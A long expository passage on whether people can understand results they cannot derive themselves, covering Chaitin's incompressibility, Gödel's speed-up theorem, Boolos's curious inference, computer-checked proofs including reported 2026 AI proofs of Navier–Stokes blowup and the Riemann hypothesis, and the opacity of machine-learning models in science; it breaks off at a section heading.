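Gregory Chaitin, another of the three, showed that although nearly all strings are incompressible, it is impossible to prove that any particular long string is. Suppose a formal system could prove, for some string, that every program for it is longer than a billion bits. A program could then search the system's proofs until it found such a proof, and print the string. Unless the system's axioms are enormous, this search program would be much shorter than a billion bits, contradicting the proof. Symbolic regression, in which software looks for short equations that fit data, may therefore find a good compression,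 but there is no general way to prove that no better one exists.

Chaitin argued that comprehension *is* compression, and that a theory is worth having only if it is shorter than the facts it explains. He also defined the number Ω as the probability that a program whose digits come from coin tosses will eventually stop. The binary digits of Ω are incompressible, and any formal system can determine only a limited number of them. Chaitin concluded that some mathematical facts are true for no reason simpler than themselves, and that mathematics can never have a theory of everything.

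The counting argument treats every string as equally likely, but records of natural processes such as tides are not generated at random, so the argument does not show that the laws of nature are incompressible. Suppose a laboratory records ten thousand gas pressures to four digits each, and the gas law fixes the first three digits. The laboratory could then replace the record with the law, the volumes and temperatures, and the last digit of each measurement. Those last digits may be incompressible noise, but nobody needs to understand them. Physicists have found short laws for much of what they have measured. Whether other sciences will have as much success is an empirical question.

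### Outcomes without a shortcut

A short program can take a very long time to run. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method of finding its outcome takes much less work than going through it step by step.

Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, starts with an endless row of white cells with a single black cell in the middle. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the left one is white, the new cell is black when either of the other two is black. If the left one is black, the new cell is black only when the other two are both white. The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and Wolfram found no pattern in how it continues. In 2019 he offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether there is a substantially quicker way to find the colour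 of a distant cell in that column.

If the only way to find the colour of the billionth cell is to compute every step, neither people nor machines can have a theory that predicts it more quickly. A machine that got the colour right would have computed those steps, and there would be no deeper reason for people to learn from it. Irreducibility therefore limits what anyone can foresee, and gives the machine no advantage except speed.

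We can still understand much about an irreducible process. Anyone can learn Rule 30 in a minute and explain any cell's colour from the three cells above it. Parts of the pattern are also predictable. From the second step on, its two leftmost cells are always black, the third is white, and the fourth alternates between white and black. This follows from the rule, so we know that after a million steps the pattern begins black, black, white, white, without having to run them. Similarly, predicting where one molecule of a gas will be in an hour might require following every collision in its container, but the pressure depends only on averages. Scientists who face an irreducible process can look for predictable features like these, although the features they care about may not be among them.

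### Gödel's speed-up theorem

The maze that the rat cannot solve has 25 right turns up to the ninety-seventh branch. A person has to remember all 25 unless they have the concept of a prime number, which reduces the list to a single instruction to turn right at every prime-numbered branch. A new concept can shorten a proof by far more than this.

First-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics textbooks, lets people make statements about all individuals of some kind, such as all numbers. Second-order logic adds statements about all properties of those individuals, or equivalently about all sets of them. Third-order logic adds properties of properties, and so on. In 1936 Gödel published a short paper on how each such step affects the length of proofs. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) explains the result. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, infinitely many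 theorems have a shortest proof in the weaker system that is longer than f(n), where n is the length of their shortest proof in the stronger system. A theorem with a hundred-line proof in second-order arithmetic might need a first-order proof of more than 2¹⁰⁰ lines, or of more than any larger number one chooses to compute from 100.

Gödel never gave a proof. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, says that others later proved the claim for length in symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for the number of steps, which was Gödel's own measure. One example of why the claim holds is a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof of under a billion symbols in the weaker system". If it were false, the weaker system would have a proof of a false sentence. So if the system is sound, the sentence is true, and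 its shortest proof there has at least a billion symbols. The weaker system can prove it by checking every shorter candidate, which would take far too long. A stronger system that can prove the weaker one consistent can prove the sentence in comparatively few lines.

That sentence is artificial, because it is about its own proofs. The logician George Boolos found an example with more ordinary content.

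### Boolos's curious inference

Boolos published "A Curious Inference" in 1987. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out its five premises, which are easiest to follow if we read them as being about positive whole numbers:

1. f(n, 1) = 2
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
4. 1 has the property D.
5. If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

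The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D.

The first three premises define a function that grows extremely fast. Premises 1 and 2 make f(1, x) equal to twice x. Premise 3 makes each value of f(2, x) double the previous one, so f(2, x) is 2ˣ. The values of f(3, x) start 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and each value after the first is 2 raised to the power of the one before. The fifth value has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, with 65,536 twos in it, and f(5, 5) is far larger still.

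A first-order proof could start with premise 4 and apply premise 5 over and over until it reached f(5, 5). Boolos showed that every proof in the textbook system he considered has at least f(4, 4) symbols, too many for any creature or device to write down. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, give an even larger figure, comparable to f(5, 5), for systems in which proofs cannot use intermediate lemmas. A posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, *inductive proofs of validity*, describes a related example whose first-order proofs need more symbols than a tower of a thousand twos, even when lemmas are allowed.

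The second-order proof fits on about a page and depends on one new concept. A set is *inductive* if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Premises 4 and 5 imply that the things with property D also form an inductive set, so everything in N has property D. The remaining step is to show that f(5, 5) is in N.

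The first of the values f(1, x) is f(1, 1) = 2, which is in N, and each later one is the previous one plus 2, so all of them are in N. If, for some n, f(n, y) is in N whenever y is, then the same is true of n + 1. The first value, f(n + 1, 1), is again 2. By premise 3, each later value comes from applying f(n, …) to the value before it, which is already in N, so the result is also in N. The claim therefore holds for 1, then 2, then 3, and so on for every n in N. So f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are, and in particular f(5, 5) is in N and has property D.

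A reader can follow this argument without calculating f(5, 5). Having followed it, she can also say at once that f(6, 6) has property D, and that the conclusion might fail without premise 5. By the tests of understanding relevant to this subject, she understands the result, even though its first-order proof would not fit in the universe.

The definition of N is the step that first-order logic cannot express, because "belongs to every inductive set" is a statement about all sets of a certain kind. People are so used to thinking about whole numbers in this way that they may not notice they are using a powerful concept. They easily see that the inference is valid, and Boolos took this as strong evidence that no standard first-order system is a good model of how people recognise logical consequences.

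Ketland's 2005 paper has a more everyday example. If 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, at least two share a house. Most people find this obvious. To state it in first-order logic without mentioning numbers or sets, one has to write out a hundred variables and say that they all stand for different people. Ketland estimates that the shortest proof would probably have more than 100 million symbols. His desktop computer took 21 minutes to prove a version of size seven.

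### Who supplies the concept

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave Boolos's problem to several automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed rules. None solved it unaided, even though they worked in higher-order logic, where a short proof exists. The researchers then added two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of what it means for f(x, y) to belong to every inductive set. A prover called E found a proof with 45 inferences in 13.8 seconds, and two others succeeded in 86 and 231 seconds. E took about a third of a second when the two definitions were combined into one. People had to supply only the definitions, and the provers found the necessary lemmas themselves.

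The reason is that designers of such provers have concentrated on searches that introduce no new concepts, which keeps the search manageable but excludes some of the shortest proofs. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report that provers still do not generally introduce the definitions that Boolos's problem needs. Their remarks concern this family of programs, not neural networks. But the experiment shows that the difficulty can lie mostly in finding the right concept. The rest of the proof took seconds, but no amount of computing would have been enough for a first-order prover without that concept.

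A shorter proof may also rest on stronger assumptions. Boolos's proof assumes that a set exists for each condition it uses, so a philosopher who denies that sets exist should not accept it as it stands. Ketland argues that this is a problem for such philosophers, who presumably agree that the inference is valid but cannot write out the longer proof that their view allows.

When a machine produces an enormous proof, its length is no evidence either way about whether a short proof exists. There may be a short proof that people could find if they had the right concept, and lacking a concept is far less hopeless than cognitive closure. But every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has theorems that take a few lines to state and have only immensely long proofs. This follows from Alonzo Church's 1936 proof that no computer can decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is a theorem.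 If a computable rule gave a limit on the length of each theorem's shortest proof, a computer could decide this by trying every proof up to the limit. A stronger system shortens some of these proofs, but the same argument applies to it. Mathematicians can show that a particular machine proof isn't the shortest by finding a shorter one, but if they look and fail, they usually cannot tell whether one exists.

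## Computer-checked proofs that nobody yet understands

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. The question had been open for more than a century. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of neighbouring countries. For each arrangement, a computer then checked that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours if every smaller map can. Every map smaller than the smallest one needing five colours can be coloured with four, so that one can be too, which contradicts the supposition that it needs five.

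Anyone can follow that plan, but nobody had gone through all the cases by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it, and that accepting this one introduced a kind of experiment into mathematics. However, Gamburd (2026) recounts in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that Haken told a congress in Helsinki that the computer could have printed every logical step, perhaps on 30,000 pages, but that nobody wanted to see them.

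The geometer William Thurston thought the unease came from people wanting to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt that it was. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he wrote that for him the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding. Another team later cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier checked the whole argument with a proof assistant, which removed most of the remaining doubt about its correctness. But mathematicians still have no proof that avoids a long list of cases.

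The proof of the Robbins conjecture turned out better for human readers. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins proposed three equations and asked whether they imply every law of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Under the first two, order and grouping make no difference when one joins statements with "or". The third makes "not (not (x or y) or not (x or not y))" equal to x. This is easy to check, but for sixty years nobody could show that the three equations implied all the other laws. In 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune, found the missing derivation after about eight days. The proof was short enough to print in a journal, and a reader could check each step, but the equations were too tangled to show where the proof was going. Bernd Dahn and Louis Kauffman then rewrote it for people, Kauffman by drawing nested boxes in place of brackets.

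In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². They asked whether every whole number up to a given limit can be coloured red or blue so that every triple contains both colours. This is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, too many for any computer to try, so their software split the problem into about a million cases, ruled out each by logical deduction, and produced a 200-terabyte proof. People understand the method and why the cases cover every possibility, but beyond pointing to the computation, nobody can say why the colouring becomes impossible at 7,825 rather than at 6,000 or 10,000.

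Gamburd claims that for three centuries mathematicians understood whatever they certified, apart from a few contested exceptions. The triples proof looks like one of those exceptions, though it caused little distress, perhaps because hardly anything else in mathematics depends on the number 7,825. In 2026 computers produced proofs for two of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

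The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, internal friction and outside forces. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had found a flow, driven by a smooth outside force, whose speed does become infinite in a finite time. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. They produced a 166-page paper and, by Gamburd's count, 616,000 lines of Lean.

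The code compiled, and few mathematicians think the result is wrong. But when NPR asked mathematicians what they had learned from it, James Maynard of Oxford said it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not say which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the paper terribly written. He admitted that his own rushed paper on a closely related result was not well written either, but said its introduction contained the key ideas.

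Buckmaster's work suggests that people can understand flows of this kind. It continued a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed with pencil and paper for the simpler equations of an ideal fluid. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI tools to extend that programme. Gamburd cites the mathematician Terence Tao's account of a telephone call in which Buckmaster explained the main ideas in half an hour. Gamburd thinks OpenAI's proof also drew on this programme, but it came without anyone who could explain it in this way.

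### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean passes every step of a proof to a small part of its code called the kernel, which accepts the step only if it follows from fixed axioms and rules. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Mathematicians therefore don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof or know how an AI system found it.

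The kernel confirms that the formal statement at the end of the file follows from the axioms. People have to judge whether that statement expresses the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes. A commenter on Computational Complexity's blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thinks a misstated theorem is more likely than a bug in Lean. To rule out a misstatement, a reader needs to examine only the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

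A Lean check also doesn't show whether a written proof published alongside the code is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof of this that factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When they asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it returned code based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the code, but the written proof was still wrong.

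They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper breaks a function into waves and divides each by a number that may be very small. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function. The division can enlarge each term by a factor proportional to the wave's frequency, but the four extra derivatives leave terms that shrink as the inverse cube of the frequency, fast enough for their sum to be finite. The closest theorems in the Lean code use m + 5 derivatives and terms that shrink as the inverse fourth power. The Lean bound is weaker, and its proof is different. In another place, the code's bound on the effect of pressure contains a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and neither version can easily replace the other.

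Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If they did, nobody has formally checked the paper that mathematicians have been struggling to read, and the proof that Lean checked exists only as 616,000 lines of code.

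Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This claim is about handling every possible text, so people can still compare a particular lemma with a particular piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did. GPT-6 Astra took less than four minutes to find the mismatch in the lemma they suspected.

### The Riemann hypothesis

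There are roughly n/log n primes below a large number n, where log is the natural logarithm. A much more accurate formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, which is too high by only 38,263. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that would limit how large this error can become. If he was right, the error grows hardly faster than √n, and for primes below a trillion it could not exceed about 1.1 million. His hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, lie on the line where the real part is ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

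Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis was true. Understanding AI quotes Tao as saying in March 2026 that they valued the problem partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. So confirming the hypothesis gives them only a small part of what they hoped to get from a proof.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. In the statement, Alpöge says the argument derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar result in a simpler setting, where the problem is to count the solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has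 at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

Whether a polynomial vanishes many times over depends on its derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using about √X links in the chain for the primes up to X. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. In a simple example of such a conflict, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ but smaller than 2¹⁰⁰ can only be zero.

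Alpöge steered the work towards this method, but says Claude far outpaced him near the end. He admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics, and warns that his account of those parts, which paraphrases a summary by Claude, might make no sense. He relies on the Lean code to settle any doubt, and says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

The day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organisation (the non-profit that develops Lean) and the Mathlib Initiative (which supports Lean's main mathematical library) endorsed a joint statement expressing full confidence in the proof. They had good reasons. The library already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, described the year before in Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody had to rely on one written for this proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a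 probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without errors and found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written checkers also accepted the whole proof. One took about 28 minutes and the other just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that the proof was exceedingly likely to be correct, but that no human understood it yet.

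### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Reading 17 million lines at five seconds per line, eight hours every day, would take about eight years. Alpöge's statement also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated the figure. Three days later he said it had been a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as adding that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that much of it might be unnecessary.

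He was soon proved right about the code. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same results. At the same pace, someone could read it in 13 days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran checks on this version and found no errors. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the group also published a second version, meant to be easier to read, with about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one. Shortening a proof helps people only up to a point, after which it can remove intermediate steps they need.

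Even the reader who finished in 13 days might not understand the proof. Gamburd quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that understanding a theory requires knowing why a route was chosen, not just that it has no obstacles. For example, someone who understands the proof should be able to point to the step that would fail for a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. That function has a symmetry like the zeta function's, but it also has zeros off the line, so any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must use some property that it lacks. One obvious candidate is that the zeta function can be written as a product with one factor for each prime. A reader who has confirmed 76,000 lines one at a time may have no idea where to look for the step that would fail.

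People have begun to work out why the proof takes the route it does. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the proof as one hard estimate, which limits how far a certain sum over the primes can rise, followed by two well-understood steps. The first step uses the estimate to show that no zeros lie to the right of the critical line. The second rules out zeros to the left, because any such zero would have a mirror image to the right. A mathematician can understand this outline without knowing why the estimate holds, and most of the proof's 17 million lines are devoted to establishing it.

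Several groups have tried to explain the whole argument. Rubinstein set out the main argument in 15 steps and also worked on a 265-page draft, which still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other written accounts have 1,687 and 1,155 pages. According to Root.cz, AI systems did much of the work on these two, and nobody had reviewed them fully and independently by 1 December. The lack of review matters because, as the Navier–Stokes case showed, an AI system's written account may differ from the code it is supposed to explain, and the code's certificate does not cover the written account. A team at the University of Zagreb, who also relied heavily on AI, told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that they had reorganised the proof into a much clearer logical structure.

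On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), she drew on Sernau's shorter code and Rubinstein's guide, and left out the computational detail to show the central mechanism. If she has succeeded, people went from 17 million lines to a six-page explanation in twelve days. But a readable note is only a start, and other number theorists still have to work through it, question it and use it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that month that no journal had yet published a complete account, and that Maynard said no human fully understood the proof.

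### The tests proposed by Gowers and Sarnak

Two mathematicians had proposed ways to judge machine proofs before either announcement, and Gamburd describes both. In August 2026 Timothy Gowers observed that most of the machines' successes so far had been counterexamples, found by exploring paths that people would have dismissed as unpromising. He said he would be more impressed by theorems proved with methods that are new and surprising but seem beautiful and natural in hindsight.

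Gowers's test depends partly on people, because a method cannot seem natural to anyone until someone has understood it. Gamburd, writing before the Riemann announcement, says that nobody had yet applied the test to the Navier–Stokes paper. There is a hint that the Riemann proof might pass. Alpöge expected Claude's choice of √X links to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" That is very close to the reaction Gowers describes. However, Alpöge co-discovered the proof, works for the company that made Claude, and says he has not mastered this part of the argument.

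Peter Sarnak proposed a test of what a machine can do without human theories. He named it after AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. He would give a prover no outside mathematics and ask it about a conjecture that Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916. The conjecture concerns the numbers that appear when the infinite product x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴… is multiplied out. It says that the size of the number in front of xᵖ, where p is a prime, is never more than 2p^(11/2). For p = 2 the number is −24, and the limit is about 90.5. The conjecture can be stated with school algebra, but Pierre Deligne's proof, completed in 1974, depends on a large body of abstract geometry that others had built up over decades.

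Sarnak expects the prover to fail here and on most theorems whose proofs rely on such theories. If he is wrong, he says, people will know that important statements are true without understanding why, and will have to rethink what mathematics is.

Neither proof of 2026 meets Sarnak's conditions, because OpenAI's agents had access to the published work on the problem, and Alpöge and Claude drew on a wide range of modern number theory. The proofs use concepts that some people already have, even if no one person has all of them, so readers are less likely to lack a concept they need than with a proof that a machine had developed from nothing. A proof that met Sarnak's conditions would be a greater achievement for a machine, but it might be harder for people to understand.

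### Badly written, or obscure for good

Many of the mathematicians who complain about these proofs think the main problem is poor exposition. The best evidence for this view is a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI released in October. Within a few weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could put the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Radziwiłł is not an enthusiast, and in a collection of reactions in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, he says that science is about asking why and that Alpöge's proof does not answer that question at all.

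Superinteressante also explains why the exposition is so poor. A mathematician who spends months on a theorem learns which approaches fail and which steps matter, and this shapes what she writes, even if she never mentions the failures. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. Readers of the Navier–Stokes paper lack it, which is why Gómez-Serrano could not tell the important parts from the routine ones. They may have to rediscover some of it themselves. Readers of the Riemann proof, as Tao points out, can at least consult a human author, though not about everything.

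Gamburd is more pessimistic. He accepts that people could presumably read OpenAI's 166 pages, but he predicts proofs too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime. AI companies, he argues, train their systems to produce proofs that pass the proof checker, which accepts illegible proofs as readily as clear ones. He compares trusting an unread proof to holding a promissory note, since anyone with the training could in principle ask to see the demonstration, but he considers trusting an unreadable proof an act of faith.

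For five days the Riemann proof looked like the first of the proofs that Gamburd had predicted. Then the people with the code cut 99.6 per cent of it. Gamburd may be right about training, but his point concerns how systems *find* proofs, and people can ask for a better proof afterwards. Once a proof has passed the checker, people and AI systems can rewrite it repeatedly, checking after each change that it still works. This makes clutter much easier to remove, but the hard part may still have no short explanation, since some theorems have only long proofs.

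So far, these two proofs seem badly written rather than beyond human understanding. The evidence is stronger for the Riemann proof, because people have already shortened it and found its outline. By early December, the Navier–Stokes paper had been public for three months, but no comparable simplification was widely known.

Number theorists can test the Riemann proof further by trying to extend it. On 29 November Axiom Math, an AI company, announced that it had applied the proof's method to a wider family of zeta functions. Its formal proof assumes three outside theorems, and by the end of the month nobody had fully confirmed that the code states them correctly. To show that they understand the method, someone would have to predict which functions it will and won't work for, and explain why. More machine-checked code is not enough to show this, even if it states the theorems correctly.

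## Predictive models and machine designs in the natural sciences

Anyone who doubts the Riemann proof can check whether each line follows from earlier ones. Nobody can check a trained neural network this way, because the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction are not statements about proteins or planets. Scientists compare its predictions with experiments instead, and those predictions can match every experiment even if nobody knows how the network works.

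The philosopher Paul Humphreys studied this problem in computer simulations before neural networks became common in science. In a 2009 paper, he called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all the steps that matter for judging its results. In some cases, she could learn the missing steps. For example, a chemist who uses a company's secret software could follow it if the company published the code. Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque to a person if a being of her kind could never know all those steps.

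In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million adjustable values to predict the orbits of planets. A person reading one value a second for eight hours a day would need more than ten years to read them all, and would still not see how they act together. If every value matters, the network is essentially opaque to people. But a litre of air contains far more molecules than the network has values, and physicists understand its pressure because it depends only on averages. A network stays opaque unless someone can find a similar summary of it.

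Humphreys's "anthropocentric predicament" is the question of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes accurate but unexplained AI predictions as perhaps the most acute form of this predicament.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

A person can understand how a predictive model works without understanding what it predicts, and vice versa. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a brass machine that predicted tides. Its pulleys moved up and down at different rhythms, and a cord running over them added up their movements to give the height of the sea. A mechanic could understand every part of the machine without knowing why most coasts have two high tides a day, and an oceanographer could explain the tides and use the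 predictions without knowing how the machine worked.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan uses this difference to argue that people can come to understand a phenomenon with a model whose inner workings they cannot see. She starts with the idea that the details of a calculation often don't matter. A program can compute 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by going through the numbers in a loop, or by repeatedly calling itself on the next smaller number. As Kaiser and colleagues explain in their account of her argument, a scientist who needs the answer has no reason to care which method the program uses.

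Sullivan accepts that a scientist cannot gain understanding from a model without a general idea of what it responds to. The scientist also needs evidence from outside the model that what it responds to is really connected with the phenomenon. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*, and thinks that this, rather than the network's complexity, limits understanding.

One of her examples is a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Dermatologists already knew that a lesion's appearance helps show whether it is cancerous, so the link between appearance and disease has good support. Other researchers claimed that a network could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. It did better than chance, but it might have been responding to grooming or camera angle. People can learn much more from the first network, even though the two are about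 equally opaque.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that Sullivan's claim depends on what she means by understanding. If understanding means grasping some facts about a phenomenon, she is right, but the claim is weak. If it means being able to explain the phenomenon, they think she is wrong, because someone who does not know how a network connects its inputs to its outputs cannot use it to explain why they are connected.

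Another objection is that the outside evidence seems to provide the whole explanation. Dermatologists could explain why an irregular lesion is suspicious before they had the network, which made diagnosis faster but added nothing to the explanation. A defender of Sullivan can answer that a model may reveal a connection nobody suspected, and so show scientists where to look for an explanation. Kaiser and colleagues mention a comparison with microscopes, which also reveal things that people could not otherwise see but still have to explain themselves.

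### What AlphaFold explains about proteins

Protein-structure prediction is a good test of Sullivan's argument because the outside evidence is unusually strong. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In a 2020 competition, most of its predictions came close to laboratory measurements that the organisers had held back.

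Biologists also know roughly what the network responds to. It compares a protein with related proteins from other species. If two places in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in only one of them would spoil the fit.

AlphaFold should therefore yield understanding by Sullivan's standard, and in one way it does. A biologist who finds that a mutation changes the pocket where a drug binds can explain why the drug has stopped working. Her explanation uses the protein's shape, and it does not matter whether a neural network predicted that shape or researchers spent years determining it with X-rays.

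She still cannot say why the chain folds into that shape. Kaiser and colleagues quote the chemist Alan Fersht, who pointed out that working out how a protein folds is a different challenge from predicting its structure. Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters (2022) gave AlphaFold 2 several proteins, each with a single amino acid change that experiments had shown to disrupt its structure. The network predicted shapes close to the normal ones. One likely reason is that related proteins in living species differ mostly by changes that did not ruin them, and so provide little information about changes that would. Räz and Beisbart are therefore right about folding, though Sullivan is also right that biologists can use an opaque model to explain what a folded protein does.

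### Counting the variables in a video

Biologists at least know that protein models predict the positions of atoms. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (2022), Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University asked whether a network could work out for itself which quantities to describe.

One of their test cases was a double pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of another rod. Physicists describe its state with four numbers: the angles of the two rods and how fast each angle is changing. Chen and colleagues trained a network on video of the pendulum, without giving it any information about physics. The network compressed each pair of frames into a list of numbers and predicted the next frames from the list. The researchers then estimated that the lists contained about 4.7 independent quantities. They considered this close enough to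 four, and trained a second network to make its predictions from only four numbers.

It could do so, but the four numbers were not the ones in the textbooks. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the rods. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. They also filmed systems with no standard list of variables. The estimated number of variables was about eight for a lava lamp, eight for an inflatable dancing figure like those outside car dealers, and about 24 for the flames in a fireplace.

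The two mysterious numbers may be combinations of familiar quantities rather than new physics. The sum and difference of the pendulum's two angles describe it just as completely as the angles themselves, because both angles can be calculated from them. The same is true of endless more complicated combinations. Physicists prefer the angles because they make the equations shorter and are easy to see, but training a network only to predict the next frames does not favor them. Counting the variables was still useful, because it helps a physicist studying an unfamiliar system to know how many quantities to look for.

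### Learning from designs in quantum optics

A machine-made design is easier to study than a network, because people can examine the design itself and ignore the software that produced it. For example, they can remove a mirror from a proposed instrument, run the simulation again and see what changes.

Mario Krenn has worked in this way for about a decade. His software designs experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are linked even when they are far apart. In 2017, one of its designs led him and his colleagues to a new way to entangle photons, but Krenn and Champion say it usually took them weeks to understand the physics of a computer-made solution. A later program, Theseus, draws each experiment as a network of points and lines and removes every unnecessary line. Scientific American reports that Krenn's group could understand its solutions almost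 immediately. When Theseus solved a problem about photons with two possible states, the group saw at once why the solution worked and extended it to photons with more states. Applying an idea to a new problem is one sign of understanding, and the group could do so here because Theseus presented its answer in a different form.

Experts can mistake a working machine design for an error. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed an experiment that entangles two photons that have never interacted. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Krenn's student Sören Arlt had software look for the best way to do this. The layout it produced was nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was convinced it was a mistake. But the design was simpler than the original and used ideas from a separate field, the study of how several photons interfere. The group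 confirmed by mathematical analysis that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

### Fifty gravitational-wave detectors

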